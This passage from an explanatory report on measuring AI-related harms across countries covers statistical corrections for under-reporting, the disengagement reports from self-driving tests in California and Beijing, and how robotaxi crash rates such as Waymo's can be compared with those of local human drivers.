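The number of injuries per death must come from a place that has counted both carefully. If a thorough study in one country found 50 injuries for every death, and another country recorded six deaths, the estimate for the second country is 300 injuries. This assumes that a crash or failure is equally likely to be fatal in both places. The assumption would be wrong if one country had slower traffic or better hospitals, since both reduce deaths without necessarily reducing injuries.

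Even deaths can go missing on a large scale. The World Health Organization's *Global Status Report on Road Safety 2018* compared official road deaths with its own estimates, mostly for 2016:

| | Official deaths | Official rate per 100,000 people | WHO estimate | WHO rate per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 58,022 | 4.1 | 256,180 | 18.2 |
| United States | 35,092 | 10.9 | 39,888 | 12.4 |

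Official figures showed Americans as more than twice as likely as Chinese people to die on the road, but the WHO estimated that Chinese people were about 1.5 times as likely as Americans to do so. The official counts included about 23% of the estimated deaths in China and 88% in the United States. The WHO's estimates also have errors, but these would have to be very large for the official ranking to be right. One common cause of such gaps is that the police never learn that a victim later died in hospital.

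Anchoring should work better for driverless taxis than for chatbots. A fatal robotaxi crash happens in public, and bystanders can see that nobody was driving. After a suicide, relatives may discover a chatbot's role only if they can read the conversations. The AI Incident Database lists one such death in Montreal in July 2025, but added it only in mid-2026. An analyst could therefore have a complete count of suicides and still miss most of those in which a chatbot played a part.

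Deaths involving a particular AI system are also rare, so chance has a large effect on the yearly count. If a country recorded three in a year, the underlying average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. Counts of injuries that need hospital treatment are larger but less complete.

### Comparing minor and severe events

The ratio of minor to severe events can reveal under-reporting without an outside estimate of the total. Suppose two countries run similar robotaxis on similar roads for the same number of miles. Country A publishes 400 minor injuries and 10 severe ones, and country B publishes 60 and 12. That is 40 minor injuries for each severe one in A but five in B. If the true ratio is the same in both, B records minor injuries, relative to severe ones, at one eighth the rate that A does.

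The analyst can correct the totals by also assuming that both countries capture every severe injury and that A captures 80% of minor ones. B then captures 10% of minor injuries, and the corrected numbers of minor injuries are 500 in A and 600 in B. B probably had more injuries than A, although A published nearly six times as many.

Road safety research supports the idea that less severe incidents are less likely to be reported. *Incomplete Accident Reporting* (Elvik and Mysen, 1999) combined studies from 13 mostly wealthy countries. On average, official statistics included 95% of road deaths and 70% of injuries that led to a hospital stay, but only 25% of injuries treated in outpatient clinics and 10% of those treated outside hospitals. If there were 100 outpatient injuries for every death, official figures would show about 26 for every recorded death. The reported share of hospital-treated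 injuries ranged from 21% to 88% between countries, so a single correction for every country would not work.

This method can mislead because countries' ratios can differ for reasons other than under-reporting. Robotaxis that only drive slowly in city centres should cause many bruises and few deaths, while those on motorways may have fewer but worse crashes. An analyst who mistook that difference for under-reporting would add minor injuries that never happened to the motorway fleet's total. Analysts can reduce this risk by comparing similar systems in similar conditions and by checking whether a country's ratio changed when its reporting improved.

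News databases are poorly suited to this method because journalists everywhere prefer dramatic events. The OECD's monitor labels the severity of each event, so anyone could calculate a ratio for each country, but that ratio would partly measure how bad a failure has to be before a local newspaper covers it. The method would be more useful with company logs or insurance claims, because companies and claimants have reasons to record small events.

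### Comparing two lists

Another way to estimate the missing events is to see how much two incomplete lists overlap. Ecologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. If few fish in the second batch have marks, the lake must hold many that nobody has caught. Epidemiologists use the same method with lists of patients.

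For two lists of incidents, P and Q, the formula is:

estimated total = (events on P × events on Q) ÷ events on both

Suppose list P has 60 robotaxi injuries from one country and year, list Q has 40, and 24 appear on both. P contains 24 of Q's 40 events, or 60%. If P also contains 60% of all events, its 60 entries imply a total of 100. Together the lists contain 76 different events, so about 24 are missing from both. A common correction for small numbers adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives a total of 99 here.

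Razzak and Luby (1998) used this method to estimate road deaths and injuries in Karachi, Pakistan, from police records and ambulance logs. They estimated at least 972 deaths and 18,936 injuries in less than a year. The police had recorded 56% of the deaths and only 4% of the injuries. A comparison based on the police's injury figures would have made Karachi's roads look much safer than they were.

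The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an event's presence on one does not change its chance of being on the other. Lists that draw on the same news violate this assumption. Suppose that there were 200 injuries in the example and newspapers covered only 100. P's editors found 60% of the covered injuries and Q's found 40%, without consulting each other. The lists would then have 60 and 40 entries with 24 in common, as before, and the formula would again give 100, omitting the 100 injuries that newspapers did not cover.

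If newspapers cover a fraction *q* of events and the two lists draw independently from the covered events, the estimate approaches *q* times the true total. This is especially damaging for comparisons between countries. If two countries each had 200 injuries but the press covered 80% in one and 20% in the other, the estimates would be 160 and 40, a difference due entirely to press coverage.

The existing databases clearly share sources. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on much of the same material. According to Agarwal and Nene, AIAAIC had also submitted 25 incidents to the AI Incident Database by May 2024. Copying entries between databases lowers the estimate further. If Q gave P ten entries that P had missed, P would grow to 70 and the overlap to 34. The estimate would fall from 100 to 82, although the number of injuries would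 be the same.

Matching errors can instead raise the estimate. If the analyst failed to recognise eight of the 24 shared events because the lists described them differently, the overlap would shrink to 16 and the estimate would rise to 150. Duplicates also raise the estimate because they lengthen a list without adding to the overlap. The OECD's monitor would therefore need careful cleaning first. After cleaning, shared news coverage would still bias the estimate downwards, so the result is best treated as a rough minimum.

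A better pair would include at least one list that does not depend on the news, such as insurance claims or hospital records. Regulators' files are only partly independent, since news stories prompt some of their investigations. With three or more lists, statisticians can model the links between pairs of lists, but they still can't detect events missing from every list for the same reason. The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and public submissions to its monitor. If it labels each entry's source, researchers could separate the lists and compare them.

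These methods may all work poorly for harms that are very common or very private. For harms such as sexual deepfakes and harmful chatbot conversations, Mengesha and colleagues recommend using surveys, along with data from the companies that run the systems. A survey that asked the same questions in several countries would also not depend on differences in press coverage, although people in some countries may be less willing to say they were victims.

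### When more reports are good news

A country's count of drug side effects can depend strongly on its reporting system. *Global Patterns of Adverse Drug Reactions Over a Decade* (Aagaard, Strandell and colleagues, 2012) analysed reports in the WHO's international database. High-income countries sent between 3 and 613 reports per million people each year, and low-income countries between 0 and 21. People in rich countries take more medicines, which explains some of the difference. But the countries with the most reports also tend to have more doctors and better-funded regulators, so their higher counts don't show that their medicines are more dangerous.

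The English hospital data also suggest this, since trusts that reported more did not have higher mortality. A country that starts receiving many more reports of AI incidents may therefore have persuaded people to speak up. Regulators have good reason to welcome that, especially if the new reports concern near misses they can learn from.

A company whose cars hit more pedestrians every month could always use better reporting as an excuse. Severe events help test that claim. If the records already captured nearly all of them, better reporting should add few. Suppose that use stays constant while reported minor injuries double from 100 to 200. If severe injuries stay at 10, better reporting is the likelier cause. If they also double, to 20, the systems have probably become more dangerous, although an increase in such small numbers could be due to chance.

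The test is weaker when records of severe events were already incomplete, as China's official road deaths were. A new reporting law could then raise the counts of deaths and bruises together. The analyst would need a source that the law did not affect, such as hospital admissions, to tell whether more people were getting hurt.

Better reporting is unlikely to explain a rise in incidents when the rules, the sensors and the people doing the reporting have stayed the same. If a robotaxi company records every collision automatically and its collisions per mile double under an unchanged definition, investigators should look for a fault in the cars or a change in where they drive.

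## Self-driving test reports in California and Beijing

Self-driving tests seem easy to compare across countries because a company knows how far its cars drove, and each car can record when a human took control. California and Beijing both published test reports, which people used to judge whether American or Chinese developers were ahead. They usually compared disengagements per mile and took a low number as a sign of a good system. A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving during a test, either after a failure or for safety.

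### How each place collected its figures

Until April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report each year how many miles the cars had driven autonomously, how many disengagements had occurred, and why. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reproduces the old definition of a disengagement. In a car with a test driver, a switch to manual driving counted if the technology had failed or if safe operation required the driver to take over immediately.

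Companies have to judge whether safety required a takeover. Suppose a parked car blocks the lane, and the test driver takes the wheel because it is clearly not going to move. One company might count this takeover, while another might leave it out because it believes its car would have waited safely. The head of self-driving at the Russian company Yandex gave VentureBeat a similar example to explain why Yandex had not released a disengagement report.

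The California DMV has described the reporting duty in two ways. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 changes, the department wrote that the old rule covered any deactivation of the automated mode, "including precautionary or routine interventions", but the definition in the rule was much narrower.

Companies could also choose how much to explain. TechNode's *Disengagements and the race for self driving supremacy* (2020) gives two examples. Pony.ai, a Chinese developer, described a driver who intervened as a precaution when a reckless neighbouring vehicle cut into the lane, while Baidu, the Chinese search company, would simply write "perception discrepancy". The DMV did enforce the duty to report, and according to The Robot Report it suspended the licence of one company that had tested on public roads but sent no report. But companies compiled the numbers themselves, so outsiders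 could not easily check them.

Beijing required track tests before it let the cars onto public roads. *北京市自动驾驶车辆道路测试管理实施细则（试行）*, the city's trial rules for road tests from the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, sets out the procedure. Beijing first issued such rules in December 2017 and issued new versions in December 2019 and November 2020. Both later versions required a company applying for the first time to drive its cars a combined 5,000 km or more in automated mode on an approved track, with each car completing at least 100 km and one of them at least 1,000 km. Test drivers needed 50 hours of training, including ten hours of taking over in dangerous situations.

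The Beijing Innovation Center for Mobility Intelligent (BICMI), a research centre affiliated with the government, was the authorised third party that processed applications, arranged expert reviews, followed the tests and collected the data. Under the 2020 rules, each car sent live data on whether a human or the software was driving, where the car was, how it was moving and what it had detected. For every disengagement, the company also had to hand over the car's records from 90 seconds before the event to 30 seconds after it.

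Beijing defined a disengagement as any exit from automated mode. The reporting form divided the causes into critical and non-critical ones. The critical causes included:

- system faults, such as a broken sensor or a map that failed to load;
- defects in the software's decisions, such as missing an obstacle or wrongly predicting what another driver would do;
- expected takeovers, when the car met something it could not handle, such as roadworks blocking the way.

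Rest breaks, phone calls and changes of recording equipment counted as non-critical. But software defects and expected takeovers appeared under both headings, and the form had no rule for choosing between them. Companies in Beijing therefore had discretion too, although it affected how serious their disengagements looked more than how many they reported. They could not easily hide an exit from automated mode because the live feed showed who was driving.

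| | California, until April 2026 | Beijing, under its 2019 and 2020 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before road tests | No official track test | At least 5,000 km on an approved track, then an expert review |
| What counted | A technical failure, or a takeover that safety required | Any exit from automated mode |
| Who kept the records | The company | The company, with a live data feed to a third party |
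| Evidence for each event | A description, sometimes only a few words | Vehicle data from before the event and, from 2020, after it |
| Frequency of reports | Yearly | Monthly, then every three months |
| What the public saw | Miles, disengagements and causes for each company | Vehicles and kilometres for each company; causes of disengagements for the whole city |

### What Beijing published

Beijing produced two reports on 2018. The official one, the Beijing Municipal Commission of Transport's *北京市自动驾驶车辆道路测试2018年度工作报告*, covered 153,565 km driven by 56 vehicles from eight companies. Baidu's 45 cars drove 139,888 km of this. The report gave no disengagement figures. An analyst quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China's first report on self-driving cars* thought it was meant mainly to show the city's progress.

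The other report, from BICMI, described 23 situations that had led to disengagements, such as cars driving the wrong way and cyclists blocking a single-lane road, according to Quartz's *Want to know how well China's autonomous cars are driving?*. These were types of situation, and each could have occurred many times. A reader who mistook them for 23 events would calculate one disengagement per 6,700 km. The Beijing fleet, which was mostly Baidu's, would then look about 20 times better than Baidu's cars in California, which had one disengagement per 331 km that year.

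Beijing's 2019 report is just as easy to misread. Its headline figures of 77 vehicles, 13 companies and 1.04 million km covered two years, as Xinhua's *Self-driving vehicles run over 1 million km in Beijing* (2020) makes clear, but VentureBeat gave them as the totals for 2019. In 2019 alone, 73 vehicles from 12 companies drove 886,600 km, according to CnEVPost's *Beijing self driving road test report* (2020). Dividing the 2019 disengagements by the two-year distance would understate the rate by about 15%.

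This report was the first in the series to include disengagement figures. Human takeovers for reasons such as rest breaks, changes of route and new recording equipment made up 86% of disengagements. The other 14% came from shortcomings in the system or its algorithms. BICMI did not break the figures down by company and declined to give TechNode further details.

In *Clearer view on self-driving cars offered in road tests report*, an advertorial in *China Daily*, Zhang (2019) wrote that withholding each company's rate avoided data fraud and encouraged companies to concentrate on safety. An advertorial is a weak source for a government's motives, but the argument has some merit. A public ranking rewards companies that choose easy roads or count fewer takeovers, and it could even make a test driver hesitate to grab the wheel. But Beijing could have prevented much of the fraud by publishing its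 third party's own counts.

Later reports had less on disengagements and more on the industry's growth. According to *Report lays out figures on Beijing's self-driving vehicle tests* (Zhang, 2021), the report for 2020 put the cumulative distance at 2.21 million km and listed 19 collisions in more than 200,000 km on closed test sites, with no injuries to testers. That collision rate is a poor guide to safety on public roads, because companies use test sites to try out dangerous situations.

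The last report in the series appears to be the one for 2021, which Beijing released on January 26, 2022. By then, 170 vehicles from 16 organisations had driven 3.912 million km, according to *Beijing completes nearly 4 million km autonomous driving test mileage in 2021* (Gabriella, 2022). A yearly development report on the city's demonstration area for self-driving vehicles seems to have replaced the series. *Beijing High-level Autonomous Driving Demonstration Area Ranks First in China* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2023) summarises the report for 2022 and gives totals of 578 vehicles and 14.49 million km as of March 2023, along with more than 1.3 million delivery orders.

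By mid-2024 the distance had passed 28 million km, according to *关于《北京市自动驾驶汽车条例（征求意见稿）》的说明* (2024), a note explaining Beijing's draft law on self-driving cars. These totals show how much the cars drove, but without a count of failures they don't show how well.

### The 2019 ranking in California

California's figures made it possible to rank companies by miles per disengagement, and in 2019 Baidu became the first Chinese company to lead the ranking. It reported six disengagements in 108,300 miles, or one per 18,050 miles. Waymo, the previous leader, reported one per 13,219 miles over 1.45 million miles.

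Baidu's lead over Waymo could easily have been luck. If disengagements happen independently and at a steady underlying rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. Baidu's count of six then gives an exact 95% interval of 2.2 to 13.1 for the underlying average. Over 108,300 miles, that is between one disengagement per 8,300 miles and one per 49,200 miles. Waymo's rate is well inside that range.

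If Baidu's cars had the same underlying disengagement rate as Waymo's, they would average 8.2 disengagements over 108,300 miles and have six or fewer about 29% of the time. Three more disengagements in the year would have put Baidu behind Waymo.

The same calculation for other Chinese developers near the top gives these ranges:

| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
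|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 | 8,300 to 49,200 |
| Waymo | 1.45 million | about 110 | 13,219 | 11,000 to 16,100 |
| AutoX | about 32,000 | 3 | 10,684 | 3,700 to 51,800 |
| Pony.ai | 174,845 | 27 | 6,475 | 4,500 to 9,800 |

The data are not enough to rank Baidu, Waymo and AutoX. But Pony.ai reported a higher rate than Waymo, and chance alone is unlikely to explain that gap. The intervals are too narrow if disengagements cluster, for example because one software fault causes several in a week.

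More test miles would have narrowed the intervals without making the roads comparable. Two industry insiders told TechNode that Baidu tested mainly in very simple traffic in Sunnyvale, a suburban city. Baidu replied that it tested in "diverse conditions", including urban roads. Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, did all its testing in congested San Francisco and reported one disengagement per 12,200 miles. Given that traffic, Cruise's performance could well be better than Baidu's. Bryant Walker Smith, an expert on self-driving cars, said that to look better he would "do a ton of easy freeway miles in California" and do his real testing elsewhere.

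The differences between the best and worst performers were far larger. WeRide, another Chinese developer, reported one disengagement per 152 miles, a rate 119 times Baidu's. That gap is weaker evidence than it seems that the companies differed in more than routes and definitions, because a single company's figure can also change greatly in a year. Baidu's improved 88-fold between 2018 and 2019, from one disengagement per 205 miles to one per 18,050.

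The California DMV never endorsed the ranking that put Baidu first. A spokesman said the reports "are not intended to compare one company with another", according to South China Morning Post's *Did Baidu really do better than Google’s Waymo in California’s self-driving report?*. Baidu itself told TechNode that comparing companies was "not that meaningful". The companies in the ranking all reported to one regulator under one definition. A comparison with Beijing would have the same problems and would also involve a second definition.

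### Baidu and Pony.ai in both places

Some developers tested in both California and Beijing, so an analyst could make a fairer comparison by checking whether the same company's cars disengaged more often in one place than in the other. This could show how much of any gap in disengagement rates comes from the place and its reporting rules, though not which country's developers are better.

Quartz calculated that Baidu's cars would have had more than 400 disengagements in Beijing in 2018 if they had disengaged as often there as in California. The table extends the calculation to Pony.ai and to 2019.

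| | Baidu | Pony.ai |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 | One disengagement per 205 miles | One per 1,022 miles |
| California, 2019 | One per 18,050 miles | One per 6,475 miles |
| Distance in Beijing, 2018 | 86,900 miles | 6,300 miles |
| Distance in Beijing, 2019 | 468,500 miles | 69,100 miles |
| Expected in Beijing at the California rate, 2018 | About 420 | About 6 |
| Expected in Beijing at the California rate, 2019 | About 26 | About 11 |
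| Published for Beijing | No figure | No figure |

The comparison can't go further because Beijing never published a count for either company. The expected numbers are also rough. Baidu's 26 could be anything from 10 to 56, given the uncertainty in its Californian rate. The companies' order also reversed within a year. In 2018 Pony.ai drove five times as far as Baidu between disengagements in California, but in 2019 Baidu drove almost three times as far as Pony.ai.

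Even if Beijing released the counts, an analyst would first have to match the definitions. California's excluded disengagements for a driver's rest break, and Beijing's included them. If only the 14% of Beijing's disengagements that came from system shortcomings would have counted in California, identical cars on identical roads would show about seven times as many disengagements in Beijing. Baidu's 26 would become about 185. Its cars would seem to perform worse in Beijing, although the definitions would account for the whole difference.

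The 14% is an average for the city and may not fit every company. Baidu drove 85% of the distance in 2019, so the figure probably describes its fleet better than Pony.ai's. BICMI could replace this estimate with an exact count by applying California's definition to the recorded data for each event.

Comparing the same developer's fleets in California and Beijing would solve some problems. The two fleets would probably share a basic design, and the same company would decide what to record in both places. A secretive company would probably withhold information in both. Four other differences would remain.

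Beijing's traffic may be harder to drive in than California's. Zhang's advertorial says so, and a Quartz journalist riding in a Pony.ai car saw other vehicles drive unpredictably. But officials chose Beijing's test roads, which were in outlying districts, and graded them by difficulty. CnEVPost reports that companies preferred the R3 level to the more complicated R4. Pony.ai's Californian cars mostly drove in areas about a quarter as densely populated as San Francisco. It is not obvious whether Pony.ai's Beijing or Californian cars drove the harder routes.

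Under Beijing's 2020 rules, a company that made a major software upgrade to its test cars had to stop testing them, hand back their plates and apply again. This gave companies a reason to delay upgrades in Beijing. If a company updated its Californian cars sooner, its two fleets would have run different software versions in the same month.

An engineer looking for faults sends the car where it is likely to fail, while a company that needs distance for a permit may prefer quiet roads. In December 2019, the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology published rules that required 100,000 km of road tests before a company could carry even its own staff as test passengers, and a million km before it could reach the final stage. The 2020 version cut these distances to 20,000 and 100,000 km. California created a similar incentive in April 2026, when it began to require 50,000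 miles with a test driver before a company can test an ordinary car without one.

Beijing's rules told test drivers to take over immediately when the car was in a state unsuitable for automated driving. A driver who follows that rule strictly will intervene more often than one whose employer wants to see whether the car can recover. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (*Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, 2026) recorded 30 disengagements while driving a research vehicle for 236 km on a German suburban route. After checking the vehicle's data, they attributed six of the 30 to an overcautious driver, with no system failure.

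Comparing two developers that tested in both places would help to separate these explanations, though two are too few to settle the question. The analyst would divide each company's Beijing rate by its Californian rate. If the result were about seven for both Baidu and Pony.ai, the cause would probably be something they shared, such as Beijing's broader definition. If it were seven for Baidu and two for Pony.ai, the extra gap would suggest a cause particular to one company, such as Baidu's allegedly simple routes in Sunnyvale.

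Seegert and colleagues also offer a way to make the events themselves more comparable. They sort disengagements into five types:

- the driver prevented a likely accident or another serious hazard;
- the car misbehaved but would probably have recovered;
- the driver prevented a traffic violation that posed no immediate danger;
- the car stopped safely but could not continue;
- the driver intervened unnecessarily.

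Sorting events this way requires the car's own data. BICMI had those data for every company and could have applied one standard to all of them, whereas the DMV had mostly short descriptions written by the companies. Beijing therefore had better material for a comparison, although the public figures came from California.

### One company over time

Baidu argued that disengagement rates are better for following one company's progress than for comparing companies. This is reasonable because if a company keeps its definition, routes and driver training the same, its capture share (the fraction of events that ends up in the published count) also stays the same. The capture share then cancels out when the company's rates are compared over time, however its practices differ from those of other companies.

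Even Waymo, which had by far the most data of any company in the ranking, did not have enough to distinguish a real trend from chance between 2018 and 2019. It drove 11,017 miles per disengagement in 2018 and 13,219 in 2019, an apparent improvement of 20%. With roughly 110 to 120 disengagements in each year, the 95% interval for the change runs from 7% worse to 56% better.

Baidu's improvement was much too large to be luck. At its 2018 rate, it would have had about 530 disengagements in 2019 instead of six. The figures are not enough to identify the cause. Baidu credited the rapid expansion of its testing over the previous three years. Possible explanations include better software, easier roads, or a stricter view of what counted as a disengagement.

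An invented example shows how much the choice of roads can affect the disengagement rate. A company's cars disengage once per 1,000 miles in the city centre and once per 20,000 miles in quiet suburbs. In its first year, the company drives half its miles in each and reports one disengagement per 1,900 miles. In its second year, it drives 95% of its miles in the suburbs and reports one per 10,300 miles. The rate has improved more than fivefold without any change to the software.

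Reporting the rate separately for each type of road would remove this effect. California moved slightly in that direction with its 2020 data, which for the first time included where each disengagement occurred and whether the driver or the system started it, according to The Robot Report. Engineers inside a company can also test each new version of the software on the same routes, which can make the disengagement rate useful to them, especially if they examine what went wrong each time. Outsiders who see only the yearly total cannot tell whether a change in the rate came from better software or different routes.

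### What California collects now

On April 28, 2026, California abolished disengagement reports. The DMV explained that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". A count of disengagements gives a routine precautionary takeover the same weight as a dangerous failure, such as the one in October 2021, when a rounding error shut down a Pony.ai test car's software and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds.

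The change was also convenient for the companies. The DMV acknowledges that stakeholders asked for a narrower measure to avoid the burden of reporting routine events. The public loses a data series that goes back to 2014, and nobody will be able to extend the old trends past 2026. This loss is modest, since outsiders could rarely tell what the trends meant.

Companies must now report four things instead. The table sets them against the data that Beijing's 2020 rules required.

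| Measure | What California requires | What Beijing could use |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | "System fault" entries on company forms, checked against vehicle data |
| Immobilisations | Each time a driverless car stops in an active lane and a person must retrieve it or drive it | Live data on location, speed, control mode and remote commands |
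| Hard braking | Each time a car in automated mode brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more | Live data on speed, acceleration and detected objects |
| Distance | Total miles travelled | Kilometres driven in automated mode |

Distance driven would be the easiest measure to match, since Beijing has published it for years. California and Beijing would only have to agree on whether to include manual driving.

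Hard braking is the most promising measure of performance because it is defined numerically, so companies don't have to judge whether safety required the car to brake. Beijing would need to sample acceleration several times a second to catch an event lasting half a second, and choose an equivalent speed limit, perhaps 60 km/h. A count of hard braking events would still combine good driving, such as braking for a child who runs into the road, with faults, such as braking for a plastic bag, which can cause a rear-end collision. California therefore requires companies to report how the car classified the object, and Beijing's live data also included detected objects. But California collects braking events only from vehicles with a testing permit, which leaves out cars in commercial service.

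Immobilisations would also be fairly easy to find in Beijing's data, but the definition misses some serious cases because it counts a stop only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. According to the California State Assembly, the cars eventually completed their trips, so many of these stops might not have counted, however long they blocked the road. A regulator with live data could count every stop in a traffic lane that lasts longer than two minutes.

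System failures would be the hardest category to match, because companies would regain some of their old discretion over what to count. California's definition covers malfunctions that prevent the system from driving reliably "on a sustained basis". A broken sensor clearly qualifies, but if the software overlooks one cyclist and then works normally, a company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned. Beijing's form would list that event as a software defect, separately from system faults. An analyst who compared only system faults might therefore leave out failures that endanger cyclists.

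Beijing could therefore match all four measures at least roughly, if its rules still require the same data and it chooses to publish each company's results. Finding developers to compare may be harder, because Pony.ai has moved its operations out of California and WeRide had shifted its road testing to China by early 2020.

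## Comparing crash rates across countries

Crashes are a better basis for comparison than disengagements because they don't depend on a test driver's judgement. The other driver, the police, an insurer or a hospital may also have their own record of a crash. Crash rates also apply to driverless taxis, which have nobody at the wheel to take over. But crashes are rare, so a fleet has to drive much further before its crash rate is informative.

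### What has to match

Crash rates from two countries are comparable only if both count crashes down to the same severity. American robotaxi companies have to report contacts that a human driver might never mention. According to Waymo's published safety data, 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles and objects changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) addressed this problem by comparing Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers only on crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive. The researchers had analysed 736 crash reports, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the period. If all the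 reports came from those miles, counting every one would have given Waymo about 15 crashes per million miles. Its crash rate would then have appeared more than three times the human rate instead of about a third of it.

Crash rates also depend on whether a country counts crashes or crashed vehicles. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles, so a country that counts vehicles could report a rate nearly twice as high as one that counts crashes, even if their roads are equally safe.

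Fault is harder to compare across countries because police assign it under local traffic law. Waymo avoids this problem by counting every crash, whoever caused it, but its crash rate then depends partly on how well other people drive. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. A fleet would have a higher crash rate in a country with many tailgaters, even if it drove just as well there. An analyst could also report the rate of crashes in which the automated car struck something, since that is easier to establish than fault.

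Miles with a safety driver need a separate count, because the driver prevents some crashes. In California, companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, and about 4.2 million of those were driverless, according to the California State Assembly. A fleet that reported both kinds together would look safer than one that reported only driverless miles, even if both used the same software.

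Operating conditions can change crash rates substantially even within one country. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the streets where it operates in San Francisco and 1.95 on those in Phoenix. A fleet's crash rate could triple if it moved from Phoenix to San Francisco, even if it drove no worse.

### What the US federal order collects

NHTSA has collected crash reports on automated vehicles since 2021. Its current rules, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), define a crash as a physical impact with a road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can be involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if its sudden braking contributed to a collision between two other cars. A crash must be reported only if the automated system was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds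 before it. A company therefore can't avoid reporting a crash by having the car return control to a human at the last moment.

Companies have five days to report a crash if someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is struck, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle needs a tow. They must report a less serious crash by the 15th of the following month if the damage will probably exceed $1,000, if the automated car struck something, or if no other vehicle was involved. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

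The rules are looser for Level 2 systems, which a human driver has to supervise. Companies don't have to report crashes that cause only minor damage, and since 2025 they no longer have to report a crash just because a vehicle needed a tow. Consumer Reports objected to that change and argued that NHTSA had missed a chance to tackle under-reporting. Because the reporting rules differ, any comparison should keep Level 2 cars separate from robotaxis.

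Companies reported 927 crashes involving automated vehicles in the 12 months before June 2026, according to the California State Assembly. Crashes reported since 2021 included 218 with injuries (183 minor and seven serious) and two deaths. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year, nearly six times as many as companies reported. It produced that estimate to work out the paperwork burden, so the gap is only weak evidence that companies are hiding crashes.

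NHTSA decided in May 2026 that it would still not collect data on miles driven. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early warning system for defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and adds that NHTSA can ask a company for its mileage during an investigation. An outsider can therefore calculate a crash rate only for a company that chooses to publish its mileage, as Waymo does.

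Since April 2026, California has required all companies with permits to send the state the same crash reports they send the federal government. This requirement will remain even if the federal government drops its own.

### The missing Chinese figures

To compare a Chinese fleet with Waymo's, an analyst would need its driverless distance, the number of its public-road crashes that injured someone, and the human injury crash rate on the same streets. The published accounts of Beijing's tests give distances but no count of crashes on public roads.

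Beijing's regulators may well have the necessary data, because they required live data from test cars, which should make a serious collision easy to find. But for a comparison, they would have to publish each company's crashes and driverless distance, using a definition that someone abroad could apply. Beijing's test reports can't support a claim that Chinese robotaxis crash more or less than American ones.

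### Comparing each fleet with local drivers

If both countries did publish crash rates, the roads would still differ. One solution is to compare each fleet with the human drivers around it before comparing the fleets with each other:

relative crash rate = fleet's crashes per mile ÷ human drivers' crashes per mile on the same roads

A relative rate of 0.5 means the fleet crashes half as often as local human drivers do. Heavy traffic and bad weather raise both crash rates, so much of their effect cancels out in the ratio.

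Unfortunately, the human half usually comes from police records, and people don't report every crash. In this invented example, both fleets report all their own crashes:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet's crashes per million miles | 1 | 1.5 |
| Human crashes per million miles, as reported | 2 | 3 |
| Reported ratio | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of human crashes reported | 50% | 90% |
| Human crashes per million miles, corrected | 4 | 3.33 |
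| True ratio | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Fleet A cuts crashes by 75% compared with local drivers and fleet B by 55%, but the published figures show the same reduction for both. Police records in country A miss half of the human crashes, so the published figures understate how much safer fleet A is than local drivers.

The correction works as it does for two countries' capture shares, with local drivers in place of the second country:

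true ratio = reported ratio × share of human crashes reported ÷ share of fleet crashes reported

The last term matters if a company withholds some crash reports. If fleet B reported only 80% of its crashes, its true ratio would be 0.56 instead of 0.45.

This correction could be very large for China, where the World Health Organization estimated that official figures included only about 23% of road deaths, compared with 88% in the United States. If a Chinese robotaxi fleet were exactly as deadly as local drivers and reported every death, it would seem more than four times as deadly when compared with official figures with that coverage. An American fleet in the same position would seem about 14% deadlier.

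Even a correct ratio of a fleet's crash rate to the local human crash rate can mislead, because human drivers are not equally good everywhere. Suppose two identical fleets each crash once per million miles, in countries where humans crash two and four times per million miles. Their ratios are 0.5 and 0.25, so the second fleet looks twice as good only because it replaced worse drivers. The ratio is the right figure for a government that wants to know how many crashes a fleet prevented where it already operates, but it doesn't directly show how the fleet would perform on another country's roads.

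### What the Waymo studies found

The largest application of this method is Waymo's. Its latest update covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area up to June 2026. The crash data come from Waymo's reports to NHTSA for its cars and from police records for human drivers.

Waymo adjusted its own crash data and the human benchmark to make them comparable. The human benchmark includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo uses, and leaves out freeways. A statistical model gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. From its own data, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because police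 data wouldn't count the car as a vehicle in the crash.

The crash counts in the table follow from the reductions that Waymo publishes. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals for Waymo's count. They are somewhat too narrow because they don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

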